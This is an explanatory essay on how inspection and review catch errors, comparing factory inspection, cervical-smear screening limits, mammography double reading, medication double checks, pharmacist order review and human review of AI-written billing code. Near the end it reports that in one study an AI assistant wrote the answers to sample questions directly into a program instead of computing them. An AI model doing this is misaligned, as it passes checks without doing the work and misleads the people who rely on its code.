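A bolt factory makes millions of copies of one design, and its inspectors look for copies that differ from it. Software companies can copy a finished program almost perfectly at hardly any cost. When an AI system proposes a billing change, it is changing the design, so the programmer's job is closer to checking an engineer's drawing than a bolt. A mistake in the design can affect every customer at once.

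This difference weakens acceptance sampling more than it weakens any other practice. If the company reviews 80 randomly chosen billing changes and finds no defects, it learns something about the AI system's defect rate. But it can't tell from that sample whether a particular unread change is correct, and that change might be the only one that affects the tax on refunds. The cost of a missed defect also varies far more than the cost of a bad bolt. A misspelt word on an invoice costs almost nothing, while charging every customer twice could ruin the company. The company therefore needs to do the calculation in Deming's rule separately for each kind of change, and for some kinds it should review everything even if errors are rare.

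Flaws in code are also harder to specify in advance. Engineers can rank cracks by length, but programmers have no comparable scale for how hard an error is to see. A programmer who finds 29 out of 29 rounding errors has shown little about her ability to notice a missing tax rule. Attribute agreement analysis transfers better because it needs only items whose condition is already known, and the items can differ from one another. Its results still apply only to the kinds of errors included in the test.

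A company can define some errors in advance and have a computer test for them after each change to the code. For example, the computer can check that the lines of every invoice add up to the total and that no closed account gets a bill. As with an earlier check by a colleague, the errors left for the programmer to find are mostly the harder ones.

A precise specification also doesn't help if it describes the wrong thing. Keller (1989), in *Solder Joint Failure Detection*, found that inspecting solder joints for features such as brightness and smoothness was neither effective nor efficient, and then investigated failures in missile systems and communication products. Code reviewers could make a similar mistake by focusing on names and formatting, which are easy to judge but seldom cause wrong invoices.

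Process validation also applies well to software, where it is easier in one respect. Testing a seal destroys the pouch, but a company can give the same 300 old billing changes to every new version of an AI system and compare the results. It should repeat the test whenever the underlying model changes, just as the pouch manufacturer revalidates its process after replacing a heating element. If an outside supplier runs the model, the contract needs to require notice of such changes.

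Validation of an AI system can't cover as much, however. A sealing machine has a few settings, and its manufacturer can test them at their extremes. An AI system accepts any request that someone can put into words, so it has no comparable set of extremes to test.

For new kinds of work, the company could borrow from first-article inspection. When the AI system first handles annual contracts, a programmer who knows them well could check its early changes against every requirement, without the usual five-minute limit. She might catch an error in how the system handles renewals before it repeats the error elsewhere. A correctly set up drill will put the next hole in nearly the same place, but an AI system that gets one renewal right may still get the next one wrong, so the company would need to check more than one example before relaxing the review.

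## How do hospitals and laboratories check results, and how well does it work?

Hospitals and laboratories face a checking problem closer to the programmer's than to the bolt factory's. A factory's bolts share a single correct design, but patients differ from one another at least as much as billing changes do. Hospitals and laboratories check cervical smears, mammograms, doses of medicine and doctors' orders under rules that are often decades old, and researchers have tested some of those rules.

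### A legal limit on slides per day

A cervical smear, or Pap test, is a sample of cells from the cervix, spread on a glass slide. A cytotechnologist, a laboratory worker trained for this task, searches the slide under a microscope for a few abnormal cells among many thousands of normal ones. A pathologist examines the slides the cytotechnologist flags, but usually nobody rechecks the ones the cytotechnologist calls negative.

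In 1987 the Wall Street Journal reported that some American laboratories paid their screeners by the slide, and that overworked screeners were missing cancers. Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments the next year. Roberson (2012), in a comment to a federal advisory committee, explains that the regulations that followed bar anyone from examining more than 100 slides in 24 hours. Laboratories may not treat 100 as a target. They must set each screener a personal limit based on her performance and reassess it at least every six months.

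The 100-slide limit covers a screener's combined work for all employers, and it falls for shorter shifts, to 50 slides in four hours. This gives her an average of at least 4 minutes and 48 seconds per slide. Inspectors check compliance, and in 2024 they faulted one laboratory for having no written procedure for reducing the limit on short shifts or for recording slides and hours.

New York State's public health laboratory, the Wadsworth Center (2026), has proposed a lower ceiling of 80 smears, or six minutes each. Under the search model, a screener who misses 20% of abnormal slides at the federal pace only because she runs out of time might miss about 13% at the slower pace. If she misses them because she doesn't recognise the cells, the extra time won't help.

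The federal regulations also require a second look at 10% of the cases that screeners call negative. This catches few errors. Suppose a laboratory receives 10,000 slides, 300 of them abnormal, and its screeners miss 60. A random tenth of the negatives will include about six of the missed slides, and a second screener who catches 80% will find five, leaving 55 women with a wrong result.

Rescreening is more useful for measuring performance, and the regulations use it to set each screener's limit. But five errors spread across several screeners are weak evidence of how well any one of them performs. An earlier proposal from the Wadsworth Center (2016) required the re-examined slides to include some from women at increased risk of cervical cancer, which should turn up more errors for the same effort. It also counted those slides towards the second screener's daily limit.

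Screeners also take a yearly proficiency test. They have two hours for ten slides and need 90% to pass, and anyone who calls a cancer or a high-grade lesion normal fails outright. With only ten slides, the result depends partly on chance. If each answer were simply right or wrong, a screener who classifies 80% of slides correctly would still have a 38% chance of passing, and one who classifies 95% correctly would have a 9% chance of failing. The test also allows twelve minutes per slide and includes far more abnormal slides than a normal day's work, so screeners probably do better on it than in their daily work.

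This evidence does not establish that 100 slides is the right limit. Doing so would require miss rates for the same screeners at different workloads. A fall in errors after the law changed would be weak evidence, because the slide limit and the rescreening rule took effect at the same time.

### When a machine chooses where to look

Many laboratories now use imaging systems that scan a slide and show the screener only the fields of view most likely to contain abnormal cells. If she sees nothing wrong, she can report the slide as negative without searching the rest. According to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, regulators and the College of American Pathologists agreed to count such a slide as half a slide toward screening limits. If she sees something suspicious, she must examine the whole slide, and it counts as one and a half slides.

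If no slides need a full examination, a screener can therefore review 200 a day, at 2 minutes and 24 seconds each. If one slide in five needs a full examination, the average slide counts as 0.7 and she can review 142 a day.

Gill (2012), a consultant in the field, argued in another comment to the same committee (*Automated Cytology Workload*) that almost any limit below 100 manual slides, or below the 170 or 200 allowed with imaging, would be an improvement. But he thought changing the numbers would not be enough. Roberson argued for rules flexible enough to take in new technology, pointing out that the 100-slide limit dates from before automated screening.

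Halving the time could be reasonable because the machine has done much of the searching, but that depends on how often abnormal cells lie outside the fields it selects. If this happens on 5% of abnormal slides, the screener will miss those slides however long she studies the selected fields. A lower ceiling helps only with abnormal cells that are on her screen and that she overlooks.

The counting method also gives her a reason to let doubtful slides pass, because a slide she flags uses up three times as much of her daily allowance as one she clears.

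### Two readers for each mammogram

European guidelines recommend that two people read every screening mammogram, but many countries don't have enough radiologists to do this, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. In Germany, two radiologists interpret each mammogram independently, and a consensus conference or an arbitrator may then settle the result, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Each radiologist reads hundreds of images a week, most of them normal.

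Arbitration limits the false alarms that a second reader adds. If each reader flagged 5% of healthy women, and their false alarms were independent, recalling every woman whom either reader flagged would bring almost 10% of healthy women back for more tests. With arbitration, the programme can recall only the women whom both readers flagged and those whom the arbitrator thinks need more tests. But the arbitrator sometimes dismisses a cancer that one reader had spotted, and never sees a cancer that both readers missed, because only disagreements go to arbitration.

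Even with two readers, the German programme detected only about 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The rest were mostly *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next appointment. The readers could not have found all of these, because some were invisible or did not yet exist at the time of screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found visible signs in 37 of them (31%).

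If the same share held in Germany, the two readers together would have caught nearly 90% of the visible cancers. Even that figure may understate how well they did, since a radiologist who knows that a woman later developed cancer will find signs that few people would have acted on at the time.

Screening programmes also set a minimum number of mammograms for each reader. American law requires 960 examinations over two years, while England's breast screening programme expects 5,000 a year. Such rules keep readers in practice, and they also help programmes measure each reader's accuracy, which is impossible if the reader sees too few cancers. At about six cancers per 1,000 women, a reader who just meets the English minimum sees 30 a year, and one who just meets the American minimum sees perhaps three. Even with 30, a reader whose true detection rate is 80% could easily score from 65% to 95%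 in a given year.

A second reader helps less if both readers lose concentration at the same points, because they are then more likely to miss the same cancers. English readers work through mammograms in batches, and if both take a batch in the same order, they reach the same women last. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms on Rates of Breast Cancer Detection* (Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, 2016) tested a remedy at 46 English screening centres, where the second reader went through half the batches in the opposite order to the first.

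Nearly 1.2 million women took part. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of them when the two readers viewed a batch in different orders and in 0.87% when they used the same order. The trial was large enough to rule out an increase of much more than 5% in the number of cancers found, so fatigue within a batch can't be an important reason why two readers miss the same cancers. Readers may still tire over a whole day, and changing the order within a batch would do little to correct that.

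### One reader or two

The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether every mammogram needs two readers by randomly assigning women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each examination that scored 10, and one read each of the others. The radiologists could see the software's assessment.

Sánchez summarises the interim results for the first 80,033 participants, in which radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.1 in the other group. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052). In both groups, 1.5% of women had a false alarm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports later figures of 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other, with 44% less reading for the radiologists.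 That reduction implies that nearly nine in ten examinations went to a single reader.

The trial was designed to test whether the AI group would have appreciably more interval cancers, and the latest results show that it did not. The AI group had 12% fewer, although that difference could be due to chance. The share of all cancers that screening found was also 6.7 percentage points higher in the AI group.

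This is strong evidence that a programme can drop the second reader for most women without missing more cancers, provided it does everything else that MASAI did. It is weaker evidence that one reader is as good as two, because the trial also gave the remaining reader software support, which may have made up for the loss of the second.

Radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, while interval cancers, which are diagnosed between appointments, fell by 12%. That fall amounts to about 0.25 per 1,000 women if ordinary screening misses about three cancers in ten, as in Germany. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have surfaced before the next appointment. Finding them early may save lives, or some might never have caused harm. The European panel favours the first interpretation because most were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Later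 screening rounds should help settle the question, because they should find fewer cancers if the extra ones were merely found early.

The rule for assigning readers works because cancers are concentrated among the high scores. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* applied the version of the software used in MASAI to Norwegian mammograms, and 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected received a score of 10. The other 12.9% would have gone to a single reader. If losing the second reader lowered detection in that group by ten percentage points, the programme would find about 1.3% fewer cancers overall.

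A newer version of the same software gave 93.5% of the screen-detected cancers a score of 10. It was no better than the old version at flagging interval cancers, about 45% of which scored 10 with both versions. An update can therefore change how many cancers get a second reader, so a programme that installs one has good reason to test the software again.

Software can also add a check instead of replacing one. In ScreenTrustCAD, another study that *AI software as a third reader* describes, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. As an independent third reader, the AI also scored each examination, and those above a certain score went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged them. This avoids the difficulty with arbitration, since a cancer that both radiologists missed could still be discussed, but it doesn't reduce the amount of reading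 they do.

### Two nurses for one dose

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a medicine before the first one gives it. In *A national survey of inpatient medication systems in English NHS hospitals*, 85% of the hospitals that answered required this for intravenous medicines and 97% for chemotherapy given by injection or drip. The rule usually requires the second nurse to check independently.

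Westbrook and her colleagues (2021) sent trained observers to follow 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses. A researcher who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared what the observers saw with the patients' charts. Hospital policy required an independent check for 3,563 of the doses, and the nurses did one for 36, or 1%. For 92.5%, they did what the researchers call a primed check, in which the first nurse told the second something she was supposed to verify, such as the drug's name or the dose.

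Second checks had no measurable benefit where the policy required them. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with a second check and 71 without. These rates are high because the researchers counted any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. Errors that could have caused moderate or serious harm affected 11% of doses with a second check and 13% of those without.

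The finding is uncertain because only 231 of these doses lacked a complete second check. After adjustment for differences between nurses and patients, the results are compatible with a second check doing anything from cutting the odds of an error by a third to raising them by a fifth. Nurses may also have skipped the check when a dose looked easy, which would make single checking seem safer than it is.

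Where the check was optional, nurses asked for one on about a quarter of the doses, and those doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the other doses. Newer nurses asked more often, so perhaps nurses ask when they have a real doubt, and a colleague who is given a specific question checks more carefully. But nurses also asked more often when they weren't multitasking, and undistracted nurses would make fewer errors even without a check.

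Each second check took the checking nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, which added up to about 133 hours a day across the hospital.

Earlier research doesn't settle whether double checking reduces medication errors. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), Koyama and colleagues found 13 relevant studies and rated three as good. One of the three did not measure the effect on errors. A second, from Finland, found much lower odds of an error with double checking. The third was a simulation in which 33% of pairs who had to double-check noticed a wrong dose, compared with 9% of pairs who didn't have to. That difference could be due to chance, and the two groups handled different drugs.

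Several of the weaker studies relied on nurses to report their own mistakes. One Australian trial counted two to three errors per 1,000 doses from these reports and from charts, while Westbrook's observers counted hundreds per 1,000. The wards and definitions differed, but a gap that large suggests self-reports miss nearly all errors. In an insulin trial, the double-checking group reported its own errors anonymously while researchers looked for the other group's errors in medical records, so double checking could have appeared to reduce errors even if it had no effect.

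*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), a randomised trial by Westbrook and others, was the first proper test of the independent check itself. In a simulation with planted errors, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals each gave medicines under both conditions, checking alone and checking independently with a partner.

| Share of planted errors caught | One nurse | Two nurses, independently |
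|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| Five years or more | 63.2% | 82.5% |

If two nurses each caught 66.3% of errors and their misses were independent, together they would catch 89%. A combined rate of 77.7% would require a correlation of about 0.5 between their misses. Some errors are harder for everyone to spot, but the nurses also became less careful when paired. Those with less than five years' experience caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they went first in a pair. Psychologists call this social loafing, a diffusion of responsibility that could, in principle, make two checks worse than one. The second check brought these less experienced nurses no reliable gain, but it helped experienced nurses a great deal, partly because they had done worse on their own.

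Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, argues from this evidence that hospitals should stop requiring double checks and let nurses decide when they need one. She writes that nurses in the trial were 10% less likely to detect errors when working in pairs than when working alone. That figure seems to describe each nurse's own performance, because the pairs as a whole caught more errors. Her practical argument is stronger, because independent checks added about five minutes to each set of medicines and nurses told the researchers they couldn't do them on a busy ward.

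She also cites an American children's intensive care unit that dropped its mandatory checks for high-risk medicines. Over 40 months and 4,417 patients, its staff saw no rise in reported errors, deaths or length of stay. This suggests that dropping the checks did no large harm, but error reports would be unlikely to reveal a small increase in errors.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices draws the opposite conclusion from the gaps in the research. PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* points out that 10 of the 13 studies in Koyama's review were of poor or fair quality, so their failure to show a benefit is weak evidence against double checks. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* cites a 1998 study in which independent checks caught 95% of dispensing errors. That study took place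 in a pharmacy, where a finished prescription can wait to be checked, whereas a nurse at a bedside may have to find a colleague to do the check.

Both sides want fewer and better checks, so they differ less than their titles suggest. Telling nurses to try harder probably won't achieve this. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skip or weaken the check mainly because of interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms or the lack of a second nurse. The Sydney hospital's policy explained in detail how to keep the check independent, but its nurses did so for only one dose in a hundred.

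### Pharmacists and long queues

A pharmacist usually reviews a doctor's order before the medicine reaches the hospital ward. According to *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System*, the pharmacist compares the drug, dose, route and frequency with the patient's age, weight, kidney function, allergies and other medicines. Inspectors of American hospitals expect this review for nearly every order, except where waiting could harm the patient.

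Pharmacists' review of orders finds many problems. *A Methodological Assessment of Pharmacist Therapeutic Intervention Documentation* reports that pharmacists at one hospital in Jeddah intervened 14,144 times in three months on about 156,000 orders, or about once for every eleven orders. This rate doesn't show how many faulty orders got through.

Drug Topics' *Pharmacist error rate rises as workload climbs* describes a study of verification errors at a large hospital in Houston. In one year, 50 pharmacists handled about 1.9 million orders, and staff reported 92 errors in verification. Errors increased with the number of orders a pharmacist verified per shift, and the risk was highest above 400. In an eight-hour shift, 400 orders leave 72 seconds for each, even if the pharmacist does nothing else.

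The finding is weaker support for a workload limit than it seems. A pharmacist who verifies 400 orders in a shift will make more errors than one who verifies 200, even if haste has no effect on her, because she has twice as many chances to make them. A limit would reduce total errors only if the error rate per order also rises with workload. Otherwise the same errors would be spread over more pharmacists. Busy shifts may also differ in other ways, such as having sicker patients with more complicated orders.

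The count of 92 is also far too low to include all the errors the pharmacists missed. If doctors in Houston made mistakes as often as pharmacists intervened in Jeddah, the 1.9 million orders would have contained about 170,000 mistakes, and missing only 92 would mean the pharmacists caught more than 99.9% of them. No group of reviewers in the experiments on inspection or medical images came close to that rate. Staff probably never noticed or reported most of the missed errors. If they were more likely to notice errors on certain shifts, the link with workload could also be misleading.

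### Limits, qualifications and measurement

All four practices restrict who may do the checking, but a qualification shows only that someone could once do the job. Very experienced radiologists still followed many wrong suggestions in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Cervical screening goes further than the others by capping daily work and regularly testing each person. Mammography programmes count the cancers their readers find and miss, but they set a minimum workload, not a maximum. Hospitals that require double checks seldom know what share of errors each nurse or pharmacist catches.

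The strictest rules do not have the best evidence. Researchers have compared one reader with two among tens of thousands of Swedish women, but the American limit on how many slides a specialist may read has not been tested in a comparable trial. The limit is still a sensible precaution because severe time pressure impairs detection in experiments, though even the specialists who work under it disagree about what it should be.

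### Learning the answer later

A laboratory may discover years later that it wrongly called a smear negative. When an American laboratory finds cancer or a high-grade lesion in a woman's smear, it must re-examine her negative slides from the previous five years. It must also count the cases each year in which the smear and the tissue sample disagreed. Mammography programmes can do a similar check on interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) had two experienced radiologists review the screening mammograms of 429 Swedish women with interval cancers and class each as a true negative, one with minimal signs or a false negative. This distinguishes cancers that a reader should have caught from those that were not visible at screening.

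Feedback of this kind is slow and uneven. A woman recalled unnecessarily gets more tests within weeks, so the reader soon learns of the false alarm. A missed cancer may take two years to appear, or may be found at another hospital that never tells the first one. Readers who learn mainly from their false alarms could become too reluctant to recall women.

Nurses and pharmacists get even less feedback on their checks. A child who receives a slightly wrong dose usually recovers anyway, so nobody has a reason to look back at the check. The billing programmer gets an amount somewhere in between. A customer who is charged too little probably won't complain, but one who is charged twice probably will, and the company can then trace the error to the change that caused it and the person who approved it.

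## How well do programmers find errors in code they did not write?

Programmers checked one another's code for decades before AI systems wrote any, and the best-known early method drew on manufacturing. Its developer, Michael Fagan, started out in hardware engineering, where a mistake that reached the silicon meant scrapping the faulty pieces, correcting the design and running the whole lot again. Fagan later wrote that this experience shaped how he thought about the cost of rework. At IBM he developed a procedure for finding software errors early, which he described in the 1976 paper *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*.

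### Formal inspections

A Fagan inspection is a meeting with fixed roles. A typical team consists of a moderator from an unrelated project, the program's designer, the programmer who wrote the code, and a tester. Before the meeting, each member studies the material alone, along with lists of the most common errors from recent inspections. At the meeting, one member paraphrases the work step by step, covering every branch at least once, while the whole team looks for errors. They note each error without discussing how to fix it. Afterwards, the moderator makes sure that all the errors are fixed. If the fixes affect more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

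In 1975 two programmers at the insurance company Aetna wrote a program of 4,439 statements, and teams of three to five people inspected first its design and then its code. The inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements. Testing found another 8 per thousand, and six months of use revealed no more. The inspections had therefore found 82% of the known errors.

The 82% is a good result, but it is a team's combined detection rate, and a single reviewer's could be much lower. Three reviewers whose misses were independent would together catch 82% of errors if each caught only 44%, and the Aetna teams had two chances, once with the design and once with the code. The 82% also leaves out errors that nobody had found after six months. If there were another ten of these per thousand statements, the true share would be 68%. About half the errors were logic errors, and most of those were omissions,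 which are especially hard to catch.

In IBM's own trial, on part of a large operating system, inspecting the design and the code raised coding productivity by 23%, because an error takes far less work to fix soon after someone makes it. A third inspection, held after the first tests, took about 20 more hours per thousand lines than it saved. In later testing, inspected code had 38% fewer errors per thousand lines than code reviewed in a less formal walk-through. Fagan warns that the operating-system results depend on many factors and don't represent every situation.

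### Review speed and the size of a change

Fagan's teams inspected code slowly. For operating-system code, he recommends planning on 125 lines an hour for individual preparation and 150 lines an hour for the meeting. At that pace, a 50-line change takes each person 44 minutes, or almost three hours of work for a team of four. With no preparation, a programmer with five minutes could review about 12 lines at the meeting's pace.

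He also advises meeting for no more than two hours at a time, because teams find fewer errors after that until they have done something else for a while. At 150 lines an hour, a two-hour meeting covers 300 lines.

Software teams often repeat the advice to review no more than 200 to 400 lines of code at once. The limit comes from a study at Cisco linked to SmartBear, a company that sells code-review software. The study is weak support for a precise number, because SmartBear has an interest in how people review code and because records of ordinary reviews leave out the defects that reviewers missed. If reviewers report fewer defects per line in large changes, they may be skimming, or the changes may contain many routine lines with few defects.

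Fagan's figures also give reason to doubt that one limit suits all code. The Aetna teams inspected application code at 539 statements an hour, more than three times the rate for operating-system code, and still found most of the known errors. At that rate, they could cover over a thousand statements in two hours. Twenty lines of refund rules may need more time than 400 lines in which someone has only renamed a variable.

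In the search model, a programmer with limited time misses a larger share of the errors in a longer change. In the earlier example, she misses 37% of the errors if she spends five minutes on a change. If the change is twice as long and takes twice as long to search, she misses 61% in the same five minutes. Splitting the longer change in two lowers the figure to 37% if she spends five minutes on each half. If she spends only two and a half minutes on each half, she still misses 61%, unless the smaller pieces are easier to understand.

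Most companies have replaced Fagan's meetings with a lighter procedure, in which one or two colleagues read a change on screen and comment before approving it. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) reports that most of the problems programmers fix during review concern evolvability, meaning how easy the code will be to understand and change later. Fixing these problems makes errors easier to correct, but a reviewer who writes ten comments about names and structure may still have missed a line that overcharges customers. The number of comments is therefore a poor guide to how likely she is to detect an error.

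### Familiarity with the code

Studies at Microsoft and Mozilla have linked the perceived quality of a code review to the reviewer's familiarity with the code and to how thorough and practical the comments are, according to Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) in *Plausible Is Not Enough*.

The link is plausible, but these studies rely on developers' opinions of reviews. A comment can seem useful because it saves the author work later, even if the reviewer missed a serious fault in the same file. Rahman and colleagues cite other research in which software had better quality after release when more of its code was reviewed and more people took part. Quality after release is closer to what a company cares about, but teams that review thoroughly may also write and test more carefully.

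*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment in which Hanam and colleagues tested a tool that analyses what else in a program a change might affect. The 11 participants, a mix of practitioners and students, found more bugs with the tool and reviewed quickly. This hints at how familiarity could help, since someone who has worked on a program for years already knows some of what the tool would show. With so few participants, the size of the tool's benefit is very uncertain.

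Extra encouragement may not make up for missing knowledge. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* also describes an experiment in which 183 students did five reviews each, some with a tool that turned the work into a game. The game did not affect the quality of their reviews. This is weak evidence about effort, because the game may not have made anyone try harder.

Security is another area where reviewers need specialised knowledge. In an experiment by Perry and colleagues with 47 participants, people who had an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more confident that it was secure. Rahman and colleagues point out that this work mainly concerns writing code rather than judging a finished change, so it can't show how likely reviewers are to detect a flaw. Some of the flaws may also have come from the participants rather than the assistant. But people who use an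 assistant have to decide which suggestions to keep, and in this experiment their confidence was a poor guide to how well they had decided.

### A fault that passes its tests

Suppose the billing company sells a plan for $30 a month or $300 a year. Under its terms, a customer who cancels an annual plan early pays the monthly price for each month already used and gets back whatever is left of the $300. The AI system writes this function, along with two tests:

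```python
def annual_refund(months_used):
    """Refund in dollars when a customer cancels an annual plan."""
    return 300 * (12 - months_used) / 12

assert annual_refund(0) == 300    # cancels immediately
assert annual_refund(12) == 0     # stays for the full year
```

Both tests pass, and the answers they expect are correct under the company's terms. Between the two ends, however, the function refunds too much:

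| Months used | Refund from the function | Refund under the company's terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $300 | $300 |
| 3 | $225 | $210 |
| 6 | $150 | $120 |
| 10 | $50 | $0 |
| 12 | $0 | $0 |

A newcomer to the billing team can read these lines carefully and find nothing wrong. The arithmetic is right, and it seems fair to refund half the money to a customer who has used half the year. More time with the function wouldn't help him, because he has made the same assumption as the AI system. If he adds his own test for six months, he will expect $150, and that test will pass too.

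A colleague who has handled cancellations may see the fault in seconds, even if she is no better a programmer than the newcomer, because the monthly price of $30 appears nowhere in the function. The correct line is `return max(0, 300 - 30 * months_used)`. If she approves the change in a hurry, the error could last for years, since customers rarely complain about a refund that is too large.

### Does an AI label change the review?

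The newcomer might check the refund function more carefully if he knew that an AI system had written it. Several experiments have tested whether information about the author affects how people review code, but their results conflict.

In a study by Huang and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues summarise, 37 students reviewed code changes labelled as the work of a man, a woman or a machine. They accepted the changes labelled as a machine's slightly less often. That label referred to an automated repair tool that predates current AI systems, and attitudes to such tools may be a poor guide to how people treat AI-written code now.

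*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment with 385 developers. Each developer reviewed a set of code changes that included a revision suggested in response to a reviewer's comment. Platforms such as GitHub let programmers accept such revisions with a single click. Some participants saw simple code and others complex code, and the revision was labeled as written by either a human or an AI. The researchers knew whether each revision was correct, so they could count how often participants accepted wrong ones or rejected right ones.

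The label had no statistically supported effect on these decisions, but complexity did. Developers accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex, and there was no statistically supported evidence that this effect depended on the label.

The labels may still have an effect that the experiment was too small to detect. If half the participants judged a wrong revision, only about 96 people saw one under each label, and a true difference of ten percentage points could easily go unnoticed in groups of that size. The experiment makes it unlikely that an AI label has a very large effect, in either direction, on decisions of this kind.

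The finding about complexity fits the search model, since complex code takes longer to search and contains more that a reviewer may not understand. But reviewers may also have become more lenient. Either way, a change that is hard to follow needs more time or a more knowledgeable reviewer, even if it is short.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, found a benefit from telling programmers that an AI had written some of the code they were checking. Their 28 participants, mostly students, had 20 minutes to find and repair the errors in each of three small Java programs, which were a path-finding puzzle, a calculator and a zoo management system. GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, had written parts of each program, and the researchers had chosen instructions that led it to make 12 representative errors.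 Only half the participants were told where the code came from.

Those who knew fixed 57.7% of the faults, while the others fixed 44.6%. They did better on eight of the 12 faults, equally well on three and worse on one. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.04), but with 14 people in each group, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 25 percentage points.

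Of the 14 people who weren't told that an AI had written the code, 11 said afterwards that they hadn't realised it. A programmer reviewing changes from several sources may therefore be unable to adjust her checking to the author unless someone tells her who wrote each change.

The participants who knew also seem to have worked harder. They reported more effort, and their eyes rested on the material for about 23% longer. They also appeared to trace connections between parts of the program more often, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The researchers compared the groups on around twenty measures, so one or two would probably have looked significant even if the information had no effect.

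Tang and colleagues' explanation for the improvement in repairs is doubtful. They conclude that people who knew about Copilot concentrated on the comments that had served as its instructions, but the eye-tracking figures suggest that these people spent slightly more time on the code relative to the comments. The improvement itself is better supported than this explanation.

The difference in tasks may explain why Tang and colleagues found an effect and Singh and colleagues did not. Participants who have to repair a program know that it contains faults, and if they learn that Copilot wrote it, they may know which kinds to expect. One participant said he would trust an AI system with repetitive blocks of code but double-check its logic. Someone who has to accept or reject a single short revision has less use for such knowledge. The effect in Tang and colleagues' smaller experiment may also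 have been due to chance.

### What reviewers say they do

In surveys, programmers say they are stricter with AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests (proposed changes submitted for review).

| Answer | Human-written code | AI-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks approval when some uncertainty remains | 19.4% | 43.9% |
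| Considers own reasoning through critical cases sufficient evidence to approve | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Pauses the review because nobody clearly owns the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |

About 65% of respondents said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less. Another survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), asked how willing reviewers were to accept, without further explanation, changes that had passed the automated checks. For refactors, which reorganise code without changing what it does, 146 respondents were less willing to accept the AI-written change and 21 were more willing. Even for changes that only added tests, 81 were less willing and 39 were more willing. The drop in willingness for AI-written code had no clear relation to a respondent's experience in code review.

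If reviewers act as they say they do, they should catch more errors in AI-written code than in human-written code, and also reject more good changes. Singh and colleagues did not find support for either difference. The survey by Rahman and colleagues may exaggerate the contrast because it asked about human authors and then AI systems on the same page. Reviewers may also have a general opinion of AI code but judge each change by what they see in it.

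Reasoning through the critical cases herself takes a reviewer longer than glancing at a list of passing tests, and in five minutes she may get through only one or two. Even with more time, the newcomer would calculate a refund of $150 at six months and approve the function.

### Are AI errors harder to see?

Spinellis (2026) argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that errors in AI-written code often look like correct code. Even a suspicious reviewer can miss such errors.

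Spinellis argues that a programmer who changes unfamiliar code herself probably won't get far without understanding it. But when she reviews an AI-written change that has already passed its tests, she can approve it while wrongly believing that she understands it. Psychologists have found that people often overestimate how well they can explain things, including can openers and sewing machines. Spinellis suspects that the same is true of algorithms, and that junior programmers are at greater risk because they know too little to notice what they don't know.

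People make mistakes for many reasons, such as a lapse of attention or a wrong assumption, and a reviewer who thinks about the problem differently may notice the mistake. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a probable next piece of text, so according to Spinellis even its faulty code looks plausibly correct. If he is right, reviewers lose the usual signs of carelessness, such as a half-finished comment or an inconsistent name, that might have made them slow down.

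The search model shows how much that loss could matter. Suppose the programmer in the earlier example spends five minutes on each change that looks careless, catching 63% of the errors, and two minutes on each that looks tidy, catching 33%. If 60 of 100 defective changes look careless and the other 40 look tidy, she catches about 51 errors. If all 100 look tidy, she catches 33, even though the errors are no harder to recognise and she is just as diligent.

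These numbers only illustrate the argument, and Spinellis offers no measurements of his own. His explanation also has a gap, because code to which a language model assigns high probability may still look absurd to a person. Participants in the experiment by Tang and colleagues met several such cases. In the zoo program, Copilot had given lions feathers, which participants called "ridiculous". In the path-finding puzzle, it had written the answers to the sample questions directly into the program instead of writing code to compute them. One participant found Copilot's mistakes easier to catch than his own because Copilot approached problems differently.

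Other observations from the same experiment support Spinellis. Eleven of the 28 participants praised the style and readability of the AI's code, and some said it was better than most human code. Judging by the logs, the sessions probably took place in 2022, and AI systems have improved greatly since. If ridiculous errors have declined faster than subtle ones, the remaining errors will be harder to spot on average.

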